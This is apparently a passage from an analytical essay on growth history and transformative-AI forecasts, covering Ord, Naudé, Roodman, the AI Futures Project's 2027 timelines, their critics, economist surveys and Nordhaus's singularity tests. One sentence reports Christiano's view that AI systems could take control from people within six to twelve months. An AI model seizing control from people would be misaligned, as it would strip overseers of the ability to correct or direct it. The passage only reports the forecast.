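Suppose a plateau lasts 900 years, each year on it is worth 10 units, and reaching it a year sooner adds 9 units. Making the plateau 10% better then adds 900 units, as much as reaching it a century sooner. If the plateau lasts 900,000 years instead, the same improvement adds 900,000 units, while arriving a year sooner still adds only 9. So if progress does end on a long plateau, the plateau's quality and length matter much more than how soon we reach it.

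In the example, advancing progress gains 9 if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if the end moves, so it is worthwhile on average if there is at least a 10% chance that the date is fixed. Ord gives the same figure and considers this a promising way to defend progress. He stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad.

But the 10% figure applies only if hurrying doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. In the example, extinction just before the plateau would destroy 9,000 units of value. A year's head start would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points. With the longer plateau, the threshold would be one in a million.

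Faster progress could also protect people from natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord thinks this benefit is small, because the fossil record suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century. He sees a better case for putting some kinds of progress ahead of others, such as better institutions ahead of more powerful technology. Hanson's worry about population supports this ordering, since any agreement to limit population would have to come before the technology that made the limit necessary.

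### When industrial growth might end

The economist Wim Naudé (2026) believes that industrial growth will bring about its own end. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, an IZA discussion paper, he compares it to a tumour that grows until it kills its host, and he uses several methods to estimate how long it can continue.

| Method | What would end | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Age of industrial civilization | Industrial civilization | 8 to 13,000 years |
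| Number of people born so far | Humanity | Even odds within about 900 years |
| Waste heat at historical growth in energy use | Economic growth | Less than 400 years |
| Waste heat if superintelligence raises growth to 35% | Economic growth | 26 to 30 years |

The first row assumes that we are observing industrial civilization at a random moment in its life. Naudé dates its start to 1700, 326 years ago, and finds a 95% chance that its remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. This is equivalent to Lindy's Law and has the same weaknesses. It gives a 50% chance of at least another 326 years. Naudé treats 6,500 years, the middle of the range, as an average lifetime, but most of the probability lies far below that.

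The second row applies the same reasoning to births. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so someone who assumes their place in the birth order is random should give even odds that fewer than 117 billion more will be born. At 134 million births a year, that many births would take 873 years. If world population fell to 2.9 billion by 2200 and stayed there, they would take about 3,500 years. This calculation is about how long humanity will survive, and growth could end long before humanity does.

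Naudé also argues that the industrial revolution required at least six "hard steps", such as a large population, suitable institutions and cheap energy. In a model borrowed from evolutionary biology, the chance of completing k such steps rises in proportion to time raised to the power k. He fitted a power law to the accepted output figures from year 1 to 1700 and got an exponent of 0.6. He then constructed a new output series that rises with the sixth power, to match his six steps. The argument is circular because the new series can't be evidence for the assumption he used to create it.

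The waste-heat estimates use better-established physics. They extend Murphy's calculation of how long energy use can keep growing. Naudé calculates that the oceans would boil once people released about 220,000 terawatts of heat, roughly 12,000 times the power they use today. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would reach that level in 414 years.

For superintelligence he assumes economic growth of 35% a year and multiplies it by 0.9, the supposed correlation between energy use and output. Energy use then grows 31.5% a year and reaches the limit after 30 years. The paper's headline figure of 26 years comes from dividing by 35% instead of 31.5% in the last step. A correlation is also the wrong number to multiply by, because it measures how closely two things move together, not how much one rises with the other. The estimate leaves out falling energy use per person and a move of industry into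 space. Solar panels on Earth also mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway.

So the 30-year limit applies to one kind of growth, and even on Naudé's assumptions energy use would first rise about 12,000-fold. Explosive growth followed by a ceiling is no evidence against a near singularity. Faster progress would also bring the end sooner, as in Ord's less hopeful scenario, because the limit arrives after a certain amount of growth, however quickly people get there.

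Whether growth levels off or ends in collapse depends on whether people stop increasing their energy use in time. At historical growth rates, waste heat would take about a century to rise tenfold, enough to turn mild warming into dangerous warming. At Naudé's faster rate, it would take a little over seven years, leaving the world's governments little time to agree on a limit and enforce it. If they held waste heat at 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, people could still use nearly 70 times as much energy as they do now.

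## What each view implies for forecasts of transformative AI

How soon governments would need such a limit depends on when AI begins to transform the economy, and each reading of history suggests a different date. Arguments about the date often confuse when AI systems become able to do a job with when economic output responds, which may be years later. Someone can therefore consistently expect extraordinary AI in 2028 and ordinary growth in 2035.

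### Growth history as a prior

Some forecasters use the history of growth as a prior, the probability they give to an event before looking at evidence specific to it. Bayes' rule then says

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence,

where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the event were coming than if it weren't. Suppose one person sees ten thousand years of acceleration and starts at 40% for transformative AI within ten years. Another thinks growth has settled and starts at 5%.

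| Strength of the evidence about AI | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 40% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 21% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% |

They still disagree about whether transformative AI is likely at a strength of 5, but at 100 both expect it, and their views on ancient population figures hardly affect that forecast.

Roodman's projection can supply such a prior. Davidson considered it alongside a 2020 forecast of AI itself by Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy. She compared the computation needed to train AI with the computation a human brain performs. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and she gave it about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. Roodman's model contains no information about computers, yet its median first year of explosive growth was close to Cotra's date, at 2043.

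The agreement between the two forecasts is also fragile. When Davidson started the growth model from the actual growth rate, its median moved to 2082. A LessWrong comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later review of Cotra's forecast, which found that she had assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was 200%. At 30%, a tenfold gain takes almost nine years, and at 200% it takes about two. So the two methods agreed partly because their errors happened not to move their forecasts apart.

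Davidson mainly used growth history to check whether to reject the forecast of human-level AI this century just because it seems to imply growth far beyond anything on record. He concluded that rejecting it for that reason alone would be a mistake, since the theories that best explain past growth also allow explosive growth if machines replace workers. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?* applied the same kind of check and was less encouraged. On economic evidence alone, the commenter would put the probability of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, though with a meaningful chance of one soon.

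The step view can justify almost any prior for when the next jump will come. Two jumps in about 12,000 years, to farming and to industry, suggest a chance of 1 in 6,000 each year, or little more than 1% before 2100. But Hanson assumed that growth modes last for similar numbers of doublings, so on his view we should count doublings instead of years. In his four-term fit, farming dominated for about seven and a half doublings. World output has doubled about six and a half times since 1900, so one more doubling would match farming's total and put the next jump at around 2050.

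### What the views predict

The table's last column gives world growth in 2030 under each view. For the hyperbolas, it comes from the earlier rule linking the growth rate to the years left before the singularity.

| View | Arrival of transformative AI | Growth afterwards | World growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion, Roodman's fit | Before about 2043 | Rises until the economy meets a limit | 10.7% |
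| Explosion, starting from actual growth | Before about 2082, with a range of centuries | The same, but later | 3.2% |
| Steady growth | No date | About 2% a year per person at the frontier | About 3% |
| Steps | No reliable date | Doublings in anything from weeks to a few years | About 3%, unless the jump has begun |
| S-curve | Modis's next milestone is around 2050 | Slows towards zero | Below 3% |

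The dates are for an explosion in economic output, so the AI that causes it would have to arrive earlier. How much earlier depends on how quickly firms adopt it. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and a twenty-year delay would expect output to take off in 2047, the year of Roodman's singularity. People who agree on when output will explode can therefore still disagree widely about when the AI will arrive.

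Steady growth is compatible with remarkable AI. In the models Davidson finds most plausible, growth fades as the number of researchers stops rising, so AI may have to do a great deal just to keep frontier growth at 2%. AI that did only this would not count as transformative for researchers who define the term by growth of 20 to 30% a year.

The S-curve view gives a definite forecast only if it specifies how high the ceiling is. If that ceiling is many orders of magnitude above today's level, the S-curve and the explosion look the same in 2030.

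### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does not use economic history. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, a company has one when it would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

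The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would come close to meeting Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which a superhuman AI researcher alone might not meet.

METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the forecasters most. They used its estimates to calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. They then used six methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

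| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed gained with each point on the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
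| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself. If that speed-up came partly from a one-time gain, several of the dates would all move later. But some of the extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates earlier.

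The last method also has a problem. In August, even the most aggressive settings of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Suppose someone fully trusted that model, and thought METR would report such a figure half the time if it was true and a tenth of the time if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, they should then give the figure only a 17% chance of being true. Lifland and colleagues instead accept the figure and look for what went wrong in the model. They may well be right to do so, but the model is a poor guide to what happens next because it has just failed.

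### The group's record

The group has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who worked on the scenario, wrote that its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028 when it appeared. Others on the team expected the intelligence explosion later, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, but the group has since moved its dates earlier again.

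| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An "automated coder" is AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. The August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), where Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, with an 80% range of June 2027 to October 2070. Less than three months later, he thought the harder milestone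 would probably arrive in 2027.

Changing a forecast isn't a fault in itself, and the group has also graded its old ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to 75%, and the August update put it at 70 to 90%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 90%, they would happen between about March 2027 and May 2028.

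The results behind that average varied widely. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what the group had predicted for that point, and that the 65% came largely from benchmark scores and data centres. The objection is serious because this speed-up drives the explosion in the scenario. METR's later estimate resolves it only if most of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI.

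Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP by now.

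### Critics of the 2027 date

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, now argues that they bear only on the automation of AI research. AI that excels at improving AI might still need years of data from medicine, law or manufacturing before it could outdo experts in those fields. METR's assessment contains no evidence about this step from AI research to other work, so it gives little reason to expect white-collar automation soon after AI surpasses humans at AI research.

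He also suspects that Anthropic ran more experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth in computing power for experiments would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

Tadepalli then tests how large AI's own contribution could be. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their computing power, to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a speed-up factor of about 1.3, enough to raise the overall pace by 10 to 12%.

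GPT-5.2 was already useful, so that answer leaves out part of AI's total contribution. Even so, his two effects combined give about 1.4 times the old pace, which is well below METR's main estimate but equal to its estimate with all developers included.

Naam objects to how AI ability is measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. According to the extrapolation, the best models in September 2026 should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

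A 133-fold gap would delay the forecast by only about two years and eight months if the length of real tasks AI can complete doubled every four and a half months, as METR's horizons have. With a doubling time of seven months, the delay would be a little over four years. Naam's more important claim is that the real figure is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks, so the gap is widening. If that continues, long tasks could remain out of reach well into the 2030s. But his comparison of growth rates covers only June to October, which is too short to establish a trend.

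Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, falls between the group and its critics. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also reports that Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration against Garfinkel, thinks AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months. The critics have good reasons to doubt 2027 as the central date, but their arguments support a delay of some years better than a plateau.

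### How much output would respond

Economists expect far less change in output than these dates suggest. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of around 2%. If AI progress was "rapid", the experts expected growth of about 4%.

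*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, describes an extreme rapid scenario. AI runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive by 2030, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The 69 economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median growth forecast under it was 3.5%, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

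They pointed to the decades that firms took to benefit from electricity and computers, the time needed to build power plants, and an ageing population. Such delays are a good reason to expect little change in 2030, but a weaker reason to expect growth below 7% in 2050, twenty years after robots can do almost any job. By then slow adoption alone wouldn't keep growth that low, and something like the bottlenecks in Jones and Tonetti's model would also have to hold it back. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how soon it will come. Any faster AI progress since the survey ended in February 2026 would therefore not resolve that disagreement by itself.

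Acemoglu's forecast is lower still, at a total productivity gain of 0.71%. He multiplies the share of output that AI will affect by the average savings it brings there. He expects AI to affect only about 5% of output within ten years, which implies average savings of about 14% on that work. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains that he separates easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class.

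Other forecasts in the same review range up to growth of about 30% a year, a rate that Epoch AI's GATE model also reaches when AI automates most tasks. The table shows how large an economy that starts at 100 would be after ten years under each of the main forecasts. Where a forecast covers only AI's contribution, the table adds it to growth of 2% a year.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Size after ten years |
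|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% | 122 |
| Acemoglu | 2.07% | 123 |
| Survey, expected AI progress | 2.5% | 128 |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5% | 141 |
| Survey, rapid AI progress | 4% | 148 |
| The economist Anton Korinek's fastest scenario | 18% | 523 |
| Highest forecasts | 30% | 1,379 |

Acemoglu's estimate is reasonable if AI stays limited to the tasks he classes as easy. The fastest forecasts assume that AI will move beyond those tasks. The disagreement is about which tasks AI will be able to do later, so better measurements of today's easy tasks can't settle it.

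Companies are already investing in AI as though the lowest forecasts were wrong. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how productive AI would have to become to justify this spending. Five large technology firms invested $381 billion in 2025 and were set to invest about $755 billion in 2026. In their model, that spending is justified only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. That rise alone would add a total of 5 percentage points to US growth by 2030, and further jumps of the same size could bring the total to 58 points. Over four years, this amounts to between a little over 1% and about 12% of extra growth a year. But the calculation measures what companies expect, and companies have overbuilt before, including telecommunications networks in the late 1990s.

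### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to see an economic singularity coming. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, considers an economy that produces output from labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which keeps improving at a steady rate h. Suppose first that capital's share of income stays at α. Output then settles at a growth rate of

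n + h·α/(1 − α),

where n is the growth rate of labour. If labour is constant and h is 3%, growth is 2% when capital's share is 40%, 12% when it is 80% and 27% when it is 90%.

Capital's share depends on how easily firms can replace workers with computers. If replacement is hard, people's work becomes the bottleneck, capital's share falls and growth fades. If it is easy enough (an elasticity of substitution above 1), capital's share rises towards 100% and growth keeps accelerating. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that this happens even with a constant rate of innovation. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth went off the chart after about 70 years.

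Nordhaus used this model to choose six tests, which he applied to US data up to about 2015. He counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labour with capital | Unclear |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
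| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but the threshold is more than a century away |
| Industries outside information technology show a hidden productivity boom | No |

He also checked whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest. They weren't, and a small shift in spending toward goods that improve more slowly slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

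More recent data look slightly better for the singularity on some of these tests. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% over the three months, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But a single fast quarter is normal. The annual rate was 2.2% in the second quarter, and a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows it swinging from about 4% to 0.2% within 2025. Data centres also count towards output as they are built, before anyone uses them, so part of the growth reflects spending on AI rather than anything AI has produced.

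Productivity growth over a full year is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated it at 2.1% for the year to the third quarter, and the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4%. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. On Nordhaus's second test, productivity growth has returned to normal.

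The labour share gives more support to the singularity. Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The other 47.3% is a rough measure of capital's share. Nordhaus had projected that capital's share would rise by 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2096. So even with labour's share at a record low, the economy is close to his slow path. For capital's share to reach 80% by 2040, it would have to rise by more than two points a year.

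Productivity rose 5.0% over the year in nonfinancial corporations but fell 0.1% in manufacturing, so there is no sign yet that AI has removed the bottleneck in physical work.

A sudden jump would still be possible even if the economy passed none of these tests. Nordhaus's model describes a gradual takeover by capital, with decades of warning. If the important change comes only when AI can do nearly everything, national statistics could look ordinary until shortly before it. The tests are therefore good evidence against a slow singularity already under way, but much weaker evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast.

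### What to look for by 2030

The next table gives thresholds that would favour one view over another. They are judgments, but each starts from a figure for 2026.

| Observation | New acceleration | Steady growth | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| World growth, average for 2028–2030 | Above 6% | 2.5–4% | Below 2% |
| US productivity growth, average for 2027–2030 | Above 4% | 1.5–3% | Below 1.5% |
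| US labour share in 2030 | Below 48% | Above 50% | No clear prediction |
| US manufacturing productivity growth, average for 2027–2030 | Above 5% | 0–3% | About zero |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, mid-2030 | Above $1.6 trillion | $400 billion to $1.6 trillion | Below $400 billion |
| Length of real tasks AI completes 80% of the time, late 2030 | Above 300 hours | No clear prediction | Below 3 hours |

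The revenue thresholds start from $100 billion a year, which Todd says the two companies had reached by July 2026. Four more yearly doublings would bring this to $1.6 trillion, about 5% of the US economy. Hanson observed that fast-growing industries almost always slow down before reaching that size. An industry that reached it without slowing down would be the best early sign of a new growth mode.

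Starting from OpenAI's 12 minutes, task lengths would reach about 325 hours, or two months of full-time work, by September 2030 if they doubled every four and a half months, but only about three hours if they doubled once a year. A short task length would be evidence that progress was levelling off at a technical ceiling only if companies had kept adding computing power, because progress could also slow if investors stopped paying for it.

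We can't tell all the views apart by 2030 from world growth alone. On Roodman's estimate of the scale effect, growth of 3% in 2026 would rise only to about 3.2% in 2030, which would be indistinguishable from steady growth. If growth instead passed 6% by then, the rise would be far too fast to explain by the old relation between the size of the economy and its growth rate. That would favour a step, or a new feedback loop through AI, over a smooth hyperbola through all of history.

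AI could also pass the capability thresholds while the economy stayed in the middle column. This would fit both the economists' forecasts and an explosion that had not yet reached output. Adoption would help to distinguish these possibilities. AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that fewer than 10% of firms in most US sectors used AI. If more than half of hospitals and builders relied on highly capable AI by 2030 and productivity still grew by 2%, slow adoption would no longer be a good explanation for ordinary growth, and the case for lasting bottlenecks would be much stronger. If adoption were still below 20%, ordinary growth would be only weak evidence against a later explosion.

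If AI is automating invention in general, patents or successful drug trials per dollar of research should start to rise. Patents per US researcher showed no upturn by May 2026. A 50% increase in either per-dollar measure by 2030 would be hard to reconcile with the view that ideas are getting steadily harder to find. Drug trials take years, however, so a lack of growth in successful trials per dollar by 2030 would mostly reflect projects that began before 2027.
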